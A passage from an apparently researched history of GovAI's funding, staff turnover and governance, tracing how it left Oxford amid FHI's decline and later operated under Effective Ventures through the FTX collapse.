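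Many people who left GovAI stayed on as affiliates. In 2020 its affiliates included Flynn, Zwetsloot and Helen Toner at CSET, Miles Brundage and O'Keefe at OpenAI, Peter Cihon at GitHub, and Trask at Google DeepMind. The network's growth from 16 to 21 people is therefore hard to interpret, since departures could enlarge it as easily as recruitment could. Former colleagues at AI companies and in Washington were valuable to a centre that wanted to build a field, but they had other employers, so GovAI could no longer decide what they worked on.

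Short contracts probably contributed to the turnover, but the reports do not prove it. Most routes into GovAI and FHI were positions designed to be temporary. Research scholars stayed for two years, doctoral students until they finished, and fellows and visitors for shorter periods. A departure at the end of such a post does not show whether the person wanted to leave. GovAI gave no contract lengths for its core researchers and no reasons for anyone's departure, and the new think tanks and AI companies would have attracted some of them anyway.

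The connection is stronger for FHI as a whole. Sandberg attributes the later loss of lead researchers and many junior ones to the faculty's freeze on hiring and fundraising, which began in 2020. An institute with most of its staff on fixed-term contracts shrinks under a freeze even if it dismisses no one, because it cannot replace those who leave. At the end of 2020, GovAI still planned to grow by hiring more researchers in 2021.

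## Money sent around the university, 2020 and 2021

GovAI was still hiring through Oxford in 2020, but some of the money for its work no longer went there. In May 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 of general support, which went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American charity. GovAI planned to spend the money on three visiting researchers. Two of the visitors were probably Joslyn Barnhart of UC San Diego and Robert Trager of UCLA.

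Open Philanthropy had paid Oxford directly for years, so it did not need an intermediary to support work there. It gave no public reason for using one this time, but its other grants to BERI suggest why. When it gave BERI $403,890 to help an AI research centre at UC Berkeley, it said that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly. In a later grant, it described BERI's services as difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels.

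### What BERI does for university groups

Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017 to help university researchers who work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It doesn't charge the groups it helps. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, by July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, some of it for other organisations' work. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, two of GovAI's main funders, were therefore also funding the organisation that passed on their gifts.

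Most of BERI's help is mundane. Sawyer Bernath, who has run BERI since 2020, gave examples in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022). BERI might hire a web developer or copy editor, find a research assistant at two days' notice for a month's work, pay a contractor abroad, or buy from a supplier the university does not use.

The agreement between BERI and GovAI is not public, but a payment of this kind usually works as follows:

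1. The donor pays BERI and names the university group that the money is meant to help.
2. BERI holds the money in its own accounts and sets it aside for the group.
3. The group asks BERI to pay for something, such as a visitor's time.
4. BERI checks that the expense fits its charitable purpose and the terms of the grant, then signs the contract in its own name.
5. BERI pays the visitor, the supplier or the visitor's home university.

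Suppose an American university will release a professor from a term's teaching for a hypothetical $40,000. If the money is in an Oxford account, GovAI needs its faculty to approve the expense and Oxford to set up a payment to a foreign institution. If BERI, an American charity, has the money, it pays the American university's invoice. The professor keeps their job there, and Oxford does not have to create a post or fit the salary into its pay scales.

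The route suited visitors and contractors much better than permanent staff. BERI could pay someone to work with GovAI but could not make that person an Oxford employee, and as an American charity it could not easily sponsor a British visa. This may be why GovAI planned to spend the grant on visits, even though it was also trying to expand its core team.

In January 2022, BERI surveyed researchers it had helped. On average, they estimated that 35% of the projects would not have happened without BERI, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or with more effort. Only 28 of the 58 people contacted replied, and BERI had mostly chosen people it had helped recently, so the figures probably overstate its impact. Still, they suggest that its main benefit was saving researchers time.

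A university has reasons to dislike such arrangements. If Oxford had received the $450,000 and charged overhead at the illustrative rate of 15% of direct costs, it would have kept about $58,700. With the money at BERI, Oxford could still end up giving a visitor a desk and a library card, but it would collect no overhead and have no control over the spending.

### How a committee arrived at $450,000

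Open Philanthropy used its Committee for Effective Altruism Support for GovAI's grant, whereas at most funders one programme officer investigates a grant and proposes the amount. The committee was an experiment for some of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees in the effective altruism movement. Its members were Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers who knew the organisations well. On the committee's page, Open Philanthropy did not name them but called them "a small set of close-in people".

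Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how members read material from the applicants and met to discuss it, including how much more money each organisation could use well. Each member then divided a fixed budget among several grantees and could save some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these allocations.

Suppose four members propose giving GovAI $200,000, $300,000, $500,000 and $800,000. GovAI would receive the average, $450,000. If the most generous member had proposed $400,000 instead, it would have received $350,000. One enthusiast can therefore raise a grant considerably without persuading anyone else. Open Philanthropy wanted this effect, and chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgment.

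Because the budget was fixed, every dollar for GovAI came from another grantee or from savings. The $450,000 therefore depended on how GovAI compared with the alternatives as well as on the cost of three visits. That is $150,000 per visitor, but the members did not need to agree on a price per visit, and Open Philanthropy published no budget.

Open Philanthropy said it had set up the committee because it found it hard to judge the right size for these grants and thought it was providing less oversight than it should, given how much of the grantees' money came from it. It also believed that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. The committee brought more people into the decision, but outsiders could see little of their reasoning. For GovAI, Open Philanthropy said only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and that the members'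 combined judgments had set the size of the grant. It ended the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its own teams.

The same committee also set the size of two grants, totalling $776,271, to Oxford and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Open Philanthropy said the grants were for a new office that FHI would share with CEA and other groups. Open Philanthropy was evidently still willing to fund Oxford for purposes that suited a university.

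### More gifts by outside routes

Other donors used BERI too, and in late 2021 Open Philanthropy sent money for FHI through a British charity.

| Date | Donor | Purpose | Amount | Paid to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy | GovAI | $450,000 | BERI |
| First half of 2021 | Jed McCaleb | GovAI | $17,000 | BERI |
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | Trager and Barnhart's work with GovAI | $253,000 | BERI |
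| First half of 2021 | Tallinn and McCaleb | BERI's collaboration with FHI | $495,000 | BERI |
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | FHI's administration | $400,000 | Effective Ventures Foundation UK |

The three rows for early 2021 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which lists recommended grants and warns that some might fall through. Of the three, only McCaleb's $17,000 names GovAI as the recipient, but Tallinn's $253,000 for the two visitors was worth far more to GovAI.

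In late 2020, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $218,000 for FHI's research scholars, payable to Oxford. Its published list for the next round, in early 2021, included no grants to the university for FHI or GovAI. This is consistent with a freeze on fundraising at FHI, but two rounds with different applicants are weak evidence of one.

In November 2021, after GovAI had left Oxford, Open Philanthropy gave the $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational expenses. A university's overhead is supposed to cover such costs, so donors may have paid for some of FHI's administration twice, once through Oxford's charges and once through the outside charity.

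FHI's leaders also set up a charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation. A recruitment notice, *Seeking a CEO for new x risk funding charity in the UK*, described plans for it to distribute donations, support FHI's work and become a visa sponsor, which would have filled a gap that BERI left. The trustees were appointed on 23 November 2020, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees Future of Humanity Foundation*. Bostrom was the chair, and the other trustees included Tallinn and Nick Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to FHI.

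The foundation stayed small, and its spending in the year to March 2022 would have paid for perhaps one researcher. It took in £270,351 that year and spent £72,821, according to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation*.

### The limits on FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute said in its closing statement of April 2024 that the Faculty of Philosophy had imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring, "starting in 2020". Sandberg uses the same words in his history of the institute, so the two are best treated as one account. The journalist Tom Ough, who interviewed several former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, dates the hiring freeze to late 2020. He attributes it to the university rather than the faculty, and adds that the institute could sometimes negotiate exceptions.

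All of this testimony dates from after the closure. Neither Oxford nor FHI appears to have published the terms of the freeze when it began, so it is unclear which posts and donations it covered. GovAI's report for 2020 does not mention the freeze. It calls Oxford "a rich intellectual environment" and invites interest from possible recruits, but a centre is unlikely to complain about its employer in a public annual report.

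Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 grant of $3,121,861 for FHI's research scholars, which is hard to reconcile with a complete ban on fundraising. The faculty may have made an exception, or FHI may have applied before the freeze. If the hiring ban covered new scholars, as Ough reports, FHI would have struggled to use the money.

If the freeze began in late 2020, it cannot explain GovAI's $450,000 grant, which was made that May. The more likely reason is the ordinary difficulty of spending money through the university, which former staff say was severe well before the freeze. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were already slowing it down. Several of his colleagues thought relations with the faculty had worsened after Chris Timpson became its chair in 2018.

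Sandberg says that FHI's administrators once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also says it was nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. This would have been a particular problem for GovAI, which had many political scientists but was part of a philosophy faculty.

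The rules affected projects as well as posts. Early in the pandemic Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19. A donor offered money to expand it to the whole world, but the expansion never happened because FHI found it too difficult to get the university to accept the grant, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers. BERI existed to pay for this kind of help, but Ough does not explain why FHI could not use it or a similar charity.

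### The case for the university

Timpson declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with a general statement. The best evidence for the university's side therefore comes from people who had worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's email. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges.

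These are small offences, but the faculty was also responsible for an institute that had grown larger than the faculty and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the two also judged research differently, with the faculty valuing well-cited papers in prestigious journals and FHI valuing ideas that could improve the world.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021 and sent Bostrom a letter that he later showed to Ough. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom had harmed the institute by delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom said it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

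The Global Priorities Institute, another young research institute in the same faculty, survived, which suggests that the faculty would tolerate some institutes of this kind. But its work was closer to conventional academic philosophy than FHI's, so its survival does not show that FHI could have avoided trouble just by completing its paperwork.

FHI also tried to use its largest donor's influence. It asked Open Philanthropy to make the case to Oxford's vice-chancellor for giving the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this went down badly. (Open Philanthropy also funds *Asterisk*, the magazine that published his article.)

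### How FHI closed

FHI shrank under the freeze as people left. By June 2022, when its senior administrator Tanya Singh resigned, it was back to its 2017 size. The faculty lent it a part-time administrator, who covered only a fraction of Singh's hours.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contact with his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that the institute had already lost much of its staff by the time of the controversy and its seminars were tailing off.

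To save FHI, senior staff considered appointing a chief executive to manage it while Bostrom directed the research, making it part of one of Oxford's colleges, or taking it out of the university. They also discussed transferring it to the Faculty of Physics and suspected the philosophers of blocking the move, but Ough cites no document confirming this. Many were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, even after GovAI had shown that a group could leave.

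In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

Oxford's public explanation was brief. In a statement to the philosophy blog *Daily Nous*, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution; a commenter quoted the statement in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. The university told Ough that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research, and had closed FHI after such a review. Neither statement mentions the freeze. Bostrom says the university told him that it had closed FHI because it lacked the administrative capacity to manage it, and that the email had played no part. According to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted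 Bostrom's account.

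## Leaving Oxford in 2021

GovAI left Oxford almost three years before FHI closed. It explained in a forum post that its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Oxford told the centre that Dafoe could not hold both appointments, and that GovAI could remain an Oxford research centre only if he did. GovAI therefore decided to become an independent nonprofit. The EA Forum dates the move to June 2021, and GovAI relaunched on 29 October.

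Dafoe already knew people at DeepMind. In 2020 he had published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with Edward Hughes and Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind, among others, according to GovAI's report for that year. He became DeepMind's head of long-term AI strategy and governance, a job that covered much the same subject as his old one.

### Why GovAI became a nonprofit

GovAI could have remained part of Oxford if Dafoe had turned the job down or if it had found a director who would stay there. It did not discuss either possibility in its announcement. A successor might have been hard to appoint, since Dafoe was an associate professor and FHI struggled to arrange senior posts for people from outside philosophy. Ben Garfinkel, who took over from Dafoe, was a research fellow.

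GovAI had already considered becoming a nonprofit, particularly because it expected "much lower administrative overhead" and new opportunities to expand its activities. Most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so their jobs did not depend on Oxford and the centre had less to lose by leaving.

"Overhead" here could mean the university's charges or the time its procedures took. The evidence that GovAI saved money by leaving is weak. The overheads that GovAI (2024) reported for 2023 were well above the Future of Life Institute's 2018 cap of 15%. The two rates may not cover the same things, but they don't support the hope of much lower costs.

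There is a stronger case that leaving Oxford saved GovAI time than that it saved money. GovAI wrote in its annual report for 2021 that leaving had made it more flexible in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme development, but did not mention lower costs.

Hiring and fundraising are also the two activities that FHI says the faculty had frozen. GovAI did not mention a freeze when it announced the move, but it had reason to be tactful, because several people at FHI still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation. If the freeze applied to GovAI, a new director at Oxford would not have ended it. The freeze therefore probably made independence more attractive, although GovAI's posts do not confirm this.

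Funding seems to have made the move possible but not to have caused it. GovAI had considered a nonprofit earlier but acted only when Dafoe's appointment became a problem. It was still raising money when it announced its plans, and its largest grant came about six months later, in December. If donors had wanted to pull GovAI out of Oxford, the money would probably have come first, though they may have made promises in private. Even without such promises, the risk of leaving was moderate, because Open Philanthropy had supported Dafoe's research since 2017 and donors had spent a year giving money for GovAI without going through the university.

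The break with Oxford was also less complete than the announcement might suggest. According to EA Funds, the AI governance researchers at FHI were forming their own group under Garfinkel while the nonprofit focused on building the field. When GovAI relaunched, Garfinkel was both its acting director and the head of FHI's AI governance team. GovAI also stayed in the same building as FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), GovAI's new fiscal sponsor.

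### The money for the new organisation

GovAI first needed money to set itself up. It asked the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, for $257,000 to cover three months of Markus Anderljung's salary, legal and other expenses, and salaries for the first two hires. Another funder contributed $80,000, and EA Funds paid the remaining $177,000.

Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund and wrote the public explanation of the grant, guessed that most of GovAI's impact had come from training people who then did good work there or elsewhere. Bergal also found several of its reports informative, including Jeffrey Ding's on China and one on the Baruch Plan, a 1940s American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The main worry was that GovAI would lose some of the academic prestige that had helped it recruit.

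Bergal warned readers that a grant from the fund implied nothing about an applicant's chances at Open Philanthropy. But Bergal was working for Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest donor, when assessing GovAI's application to the fund.

Two larger grants followed, both to CEA. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $591,000 from Jaan Tallinn for GovAI's general support. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,537,600 over two years, more than five times its 2020 grant.

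| Donor | Amount | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Funds | $177,000 | July 2021 | Setting up the nonprofit |
| Unnamed funder | $80,000 | By July 2021 | Setting up the nonprofit |
| Jaan Tallinn | $591,000 | Second half of 2021 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | $2,537,600 | December 2021 | Field-building |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Not published | By October 2021 | Not published |
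| Anonymous nonprofit | Not published | 2021 | Not published |

GovAI reported raising $3.8 million in 2021 for the coming years, two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy's grant. The published amounts in the table add up to $3,385,600, which leaves roughly $400,000 for the Center for Emerging Risk Research and the anonymous donor together. They would have given more if one of them was also the unnamed funder, and less if GovAI's total included the $253,000 that Tallinn gave earlier that year for Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart's work.

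(That $253,000 also explains a gap in the EA Forum's figures. Its total of "over $600,000" from the Survival and Flourishing Fund matches the $591,000 plus Jed McCaleb's $17,000, and leaves out the money for Trager and Barnhart.)

GovAI thanked Open Philanthropy for financial support in October, two months before the date of the new grant. It may have meant the money from 2020, but it probably knew by then that more was coming. It was already advertising two kinds of job and a fellowship, which would have been rash with little more than a start-up budget.

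In early May 2021, before GovAI left Oxford, the Center for Emerging Risk Research committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the EA Forum. GovAI traced the creation of a $15 million foundation, evidently the same one, to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper by its director, Dafoe, and his colleagues. The commitment was about four times what GovAI raised for itself that year.

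### What the field-building grant paid for

Open Philanthropy described the purpose of its grant as building the field of AI governance research. GovAI intended to use it for research and to develop "a talent pipeline" to bring newcomers into the field. Those were its two main activities, so the stated purpose excluded very little of what GovAI was likely to do. Still, the grant differed from general support in that Open Philanthropy could reasonably have objected if GovAI had given up training to concentrate on its own papers.

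The team at the relaunch leaned heavily towards research. Besides Garfinkel and Dafoe, GovAI named eight core members:

- Markus Anderljung, head of policy and research fellow
- Joslyn Barnhart, applied research
- Alexis Carlier, head of strategy
- Noemi Dreksler, surveys
- Anton Korinek, economics of AI
- Anne le Roux, operations
- Robert Trager and Eoghan Stafford, strategic modelling

Toby Shevlane was about to join as a research fellow. None of the job titles mentioned training, and GovAI did not necessarily pay everyone on the team. Korinek, for example, was a professor of economics. While setting up the nonprofit that summer, Anderljung had said that GovAI expected most of its collaborators to have other employers.

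GovAI advertised for research fellows and a chief of staff. The fellows could come from a range of disciplines and would have considerable freedom in their research. The chief of staff would report only to the director and take over many of the director's duties. Open Philanthropy had once worried that FHI depended too much on Nick Bostrom's time, and GovAI, which had four or five senior people and a new acting director, hoped the chief of staff would prevent a similar bottleneck.

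GovAI trained people mainly through its fellowships. At the relaunch it planned two rounds a year. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes fellows from several disciplines, some of whom had chosen subjects entirely new to them. Emma Bluemke, who managed the programme for about two years, developed it from a cohort of four with very little structure. GovAI had 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

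Lennart Heim's career shows how a GovAI fellowship could lead to policy work. He came on a winter fellowship with limited experience, then became a research scholar and later a staff researcher. Within two years he was advising policymakers on how governments could regulate AI by controlling computing hardware. GovAI used his career to advertise its training, so his case is hardly typical, but his progress was the kind of result that Open Philanthropy had paid for.

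GovAI had other ideas for building the field, including an annual conference, research prizes for students and perhaps grants to other people. It gave itself about two years to find out what worked, the same period that Open Philanthropy's grant covered.

### The dispute over DeepMind

When GovAI announced that it was leaving Oxford, it planned for Dafoe to remain a co-leader while working at DeepMind. A forum user, ofer, asked whether GovAI would still study the regulation of AI companies. ofer argued that new rules could lower Alphabet's share price, so there seemed to be a severe conflict of interest in anything GovAI did or avoided doing on the subject. ofer also quoted GovAI's research agenda, which included the legal and other tools a state could use to control AI companies, and asked how Dafoe's job would affect that work.

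GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. Most of its work so far had been fairly foundational, and it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation or praised particular companies. The reply was only partly reassuring, because GovAI also said its research was becoming more useful to policymakers, and concrete advice on regulation often requires the sort of judgment it had previously avoided.

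GovAI had not yet settled its rules but expected to take several precautions. No more than half the board would come from any one of industry, policy or academia. Dafoe would share leadership with others. Anyone with a clear conflict of interest over a job candidate or a piece of research would withdraw from the decision. If GovAI considered ranking AI companies by how responsible they were, for example, a DeepMind employee would take no part in the decision. GovAI also said it would not closely manage most of its collaborators, which would limit a leader's power over their work.

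By October GovAI had made Dafoe its president, a role in which he advised the organisation and took part in research, while Garfinkel led it. GovAI did not say whether the objection had contributed to this change, but it posted a link to its new policy in the same discussion and asked ofer for comments.

The user ofer welcomed GovAI's openness about its donors but thought its funding rules were too weak. GovAI had written that it did not "currently" accept funding from private companies. The user argued that even the possibility of a future donation could create a conflict of interest, since researchers might avoid offending a company that could later support them. The user wanted a lasting ban and asked whether "private companies" included those listed on a stock exchange.

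GovAI had also promised to refuse donations that it believed might compromise its independence or accuracy, but the people making that judgment would benefit from the money. The user ofer pointed out that bias could easily affect their decisions, and suggested that GovAI accept money from outside the effective altruism movement only if every board member agreed. This rule would have made it harder for a company to buy influence, but it would also have made GovAI more dependent on its few existing donors.

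In January 2022 ofer withdrew one claim, that Alphabet had an obligation to maximise its share price. After looking into the company's voting rules, the user estimated that its two founders held at most about 27% of the votes and concluded that the claim was "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong". The correction did little to weaken the objection, because an employee can have a reason to protect a company whether or not the law requires its directors to maximise the share price.

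### How well recusal could work

GovAI's main safeguard was recusal, or withdrawing from decisions in which one has an interest. Recusal works best when everyone can see that a decision is needed and whom it affects, as when ranking companies. It is much less effective against neglect, which was part of ofer's worry.

Suppose GovAI can afford one more researcher. One applicant wants to study licences for AI developers and another wants to study AI and international trade. A manager who chooses the second applicant has not made a decision about DeepMind, so nobody has to withdraw from the decision. If managers make similar choices several times, GovAI may end up with little work on licences even though everyone has followed the rules.

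GovAI's publications suggest that it did not avoid the subject of regulation. In October 2021, the month of the relaunch, it published *AI Policy Levers*, a review of the legal powers the American government could use to influence AI research, development and deployment. ofer had quoted a similar topic from the research agenda. In 2023 several GovAI researchers helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, which argued that industry self-regulation would not be enough and considered licences for developers of the most advanced models.

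These papers are good evidence that Dafoe's job did not stop GovAI from studying the subject, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. A large company may accept regulation that smaller competitors would find harder to afford, so support for regulation need not be against its interests. Dafoe also co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* with seven others. He may have done the work before he joined DeepMind, but GovAI evidently did not think his new job required it to leave his name off a report about government control of AI.

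### The policy as it now stands

The version of the policy on GovAI's website in May 2026 has two levels of recusal. Staff and affiliates with a moderate conflict must withdraw from the decision. Those with a strong conflict must also withhold any opinions that could plausibly bias the outcome. The stricter rule matters for someone like Dafoe, because a founder can influence colleagues without a vote. But GovAI doesn't explain how it distinguishes moderate conflicts from strong ones, so outsiders cannot predict how it would treat a particular case.

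GovAI's rule on donations now excludes "for-profit organisations", which includes the listed companies ofer asked about. GovAI kept the word "currently", so it can still change the rule.

A ban on company money does not cover donors who own part of a company. In May 2021, shortly before GovAI announced that it was leaving Oxford, Anthropic (2021) named the investors in its first large funding round. Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research took part. All three also helped to fund GovAI, Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy. They may have invested in Anthropic because they cared about safety, but they still had a financial interest in an AI company that GovAI's research might help governments regulate.

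GovAI originally named its anonymous donor in its 2021 annual report, then removed the name when it learned that the donor preferred anonymity. In reply to a question from ofer, GovAI said that the donor was a not-for-profit organisation with funding from outside the AI industry, but readers have to take GovAI's word for this.

In the same exchange ofer pointed out that the policy's list of donors was out of date, and GovAI agreed that it needed updating. By May 2026 the policy was out of date again. It still named Dafoe as chair of GovAI's advisory board and Effective Ventures as its temporary sponsor, although GovAI had left Effective Ventures in 2024. The recusal rules may still apply, but the published policy doesn't reliably show who enforces them.

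### The first advisory board

The advisory board of 2021 had five members.

| Member | Relevant position |
|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy |
| Allan Dafoe | DeepMind, and president of GovAI |
| Tasha McCauley | Trustee of CEA from July 2021 |
| Toby Ord | FHI |
| Helen Toner | Center for Security and Emerging Technology |

GovAI kept its promise that no one sector would have a majority, but the promise covered only industry, policy and academia, not donors. Cotra worked for the organisation that provided two-thirds of the money GovAI raised that year. This could help GovAI, since an adviser who knows how a funder thinks can warn against plans the funder will not support. But a board that knows what its largest donor dislikes might also hesitate to recommend it, even if Cotra applied no pressure.

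Toner, like Dafoe, had a connection to an AI company. OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September that she had joined its board of directors. GovAI's own example of a conflict of interest was a ranking of AI companies, which would therefore have affected at least two of its five advisers.

GovAI committed to accepting the board's recommendations, but acknowledged that they were "not yet binding". The director made the final decisions within GovAI, except for those more appropriately made by the advisers or the sponsor's trustees. The trustees had legal authority over GovAI because it was part of their charity.

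If the advisers had urged GovAI to refuse a donation that Garfinkel wanted to accept, they could have reminded him of GovAI's commitment, complained to CEA's trustees or resigned, but they could not have returned the money or replaced him. The trustees could have done both, even if all five advisers had objected.

McCauley was both an adviser to GovAI and a trustee of its sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre's *Trustees' Report* (2021) records her appointment as a trustee on 1 July 2021, between GovAI's announcement and its relaunch. She could take the advisers' concerns directly to the other trustees, who had legal power over GovAI, but she also had a duty to protect the sponsor, whose interests might differ from GovAI's.

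GovAI intended the advisers to take over the trustees' authority once it had its own legal entity. Until then, it was formally independent of Oxford but answerable to another charity's board.

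## Under a fiscal sponsor, 2022 to 2024

GovAI was a project of the charity group Effective Ventures from late 2021 until sometime in 2024. When GovAI joined, the group was called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a name it shared with its best-known project. The group later renamed itself Effective Ventures, and the project kept the old name. Money for GovAI recorded as going to CEA in 2021 and to Effective Ventures in 2023 therefore went to the same host.

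### GovAI's place in the charity

Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, one British and one American. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022), GovAI was a joint project of both, based mainly in the British one.

As GovAI's fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures employed its staff, and a gift to GovAI was legally a gift to the charity. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) told donors that the same applied to gifts to EA Funds, which was another of the group's projects. Longview became one in January 2022. A grant from either to GovAI in this period would have moved money within the group.

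The trustees left daily decisions to a chief executive and the director of each project. Toby Ord and Tasha McCauley were trustees who also advised GovAI. Ord resigned as a trustee in July 2022.

Effective Ventures kept GovAI's money in a restricted fund, which a charity may spend only on the purpose donors gave it for. By 30 June 2022, about eight months after GovAI joined, the fund had taken in £5,613,273 and spent £701,523, leaving £4,911,750. GovAI accounted for less than 1% of the group's spending that year.

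The restriction meant that the trustees could not simply use GovAI's donations to cover another project's costs, but it gave GovAI less protection against lawsuits. A visitor who broke a leg at another project's conference, for example, would have sued Effective Ventures, because the project itself could not be sued. Lawyers might then have argued over which of the charity's funds could pay, and GovAI would have shared the delay and bad publicity.

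### The collapse of FTX

On 11 November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. A court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. FTX's philanthropic arm, the FTX Foundation, had been one of Effective Ventures' larger donors. The people winding up a bankrupt company can try to recover money it gave away, so Effective Ventures faced possible claims for donations it had received.

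Effective Ventures reported the matter to the Charity Commission on 19 November. The British charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates at the time, according to the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). One of the charity's trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to a fund the foundation had created. The remaining trustees excluded both from decisions about the bankruptcy. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December.

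The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and properly after the collapse. They set the FTX money aside and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency before dealing with it. The Commission was more critical of how the charity, which held nearly £5 million for GovAI, had worked before the collapse. Until October 2022 new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The charity had financial rules but had not kept to them or reviewed them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

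The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. The two trustees with ties to FTX resigned during the inquiry, which closed on 22 May 2024.

By then Effective Ventures had settled with the bankrupt FTX. Robinson (2023), in *EV updates*, announced for the group that its two charities had paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of this, which leaves $22,540,000 for the American one. Robinson wrote that all of the money came either from FTX or from donors who knew it would be used for the settlement and supported that use. GovAI's other donors therefore did not pay for the settlement without agreeing to it.

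Effective Ventures hired more in-house lawyers, rewrote its policies and checked donors more thoroughly. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) explains that the British charity divided the cost of its central operations among its projects, so GovAI probably paid for part of these improvements.

In November 2023 the trustees decided to turn all the projects into independent organisations. Robinson said this was partly because the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of the shared structure clearer. Jeff Kaufman, a forum user, commented on the announcement that when projects with very different legal risks share an entity, either the safer ones take on too much risk or the riskier ones have to be too cautious. He also doubted that part-time volunteer trustees could oversee so many projects, each with its own chief executive.

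Another user wondered whether the Commission had forced the decision. Rob Gledhill, who became the British charity's chief executive a few weeks later, replied that the Commission had not encouraged it and that the charity was not acting in anticipation of anything the Commission might do. The Commission's report is consistent with this, since it contains no demand to release projects.

### Whether GovAI had FTX money

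No public grant record or donor list for GovAI shows a donation or pledge from FTX. The EA Forum's account of GovAI's funding up to July 2022, when the FTX Foundation was still making grants, lists only Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds. But it omits some known donors, such as the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

The sponsor's accounts do not settle the matter either. Effective Ventures had a separate fund called "FTX Projects", but by June 2022 it had received only £128,093, a tiny part of what the two charities received from FTX that year. Unless nearly all the money came after June, most of it must have gone into other funds, so GovAI's absence from FTX Projects proves little.

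Some of GovAI's own income is also unexplained. GovAI reported raising $3.8 million in 2021, or about £2.9 million at $1.30 to the pound. Its fund at Effective Ventures had taken in £5.6 million by June 2022, roughly £2.7 million more. The most likely explanation is that one or more donors gave large sums in the first half of 2022 and did not publish them. FTX was giving to Effective Ventures that year, so the money could have come from FTX, but the dates fit any other private donor equally well.

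Later events make a large FTX gift less likely. Effective Ventures returned the equivalent of all its FTX money from 2022. If GovAI had lost half its fund this way, it would probably have paused hiring or appealed for donations, but it doubled its fellowship in 2023. It was also not among the four projects whose funds Effective Ventures listed as in deficit that June. A promised grant that was never paid would be harder to detect, because it would not appear in GovAI's fund. Effective Ventures wrote that the projects affected by the bankruptcy had raised money elsewhere or cut their plans, but did not name them.

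### The 2023 accounts

In 2023, GovAI spent $3.9 million of the $4.2 million it drew from donations, mostly on staff and contractors, according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024).

| Spending in 2023 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors | $2.5 million | 64% |
| Overheads | $1.1 million | 28% |
| Travel and venues | $0.2 million | 5% |
| Not itemised | About $0.1 million | 3% |

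The overheads come to 39% of all other spending, which is the figure to compare with a university's mark-up on direct costs.

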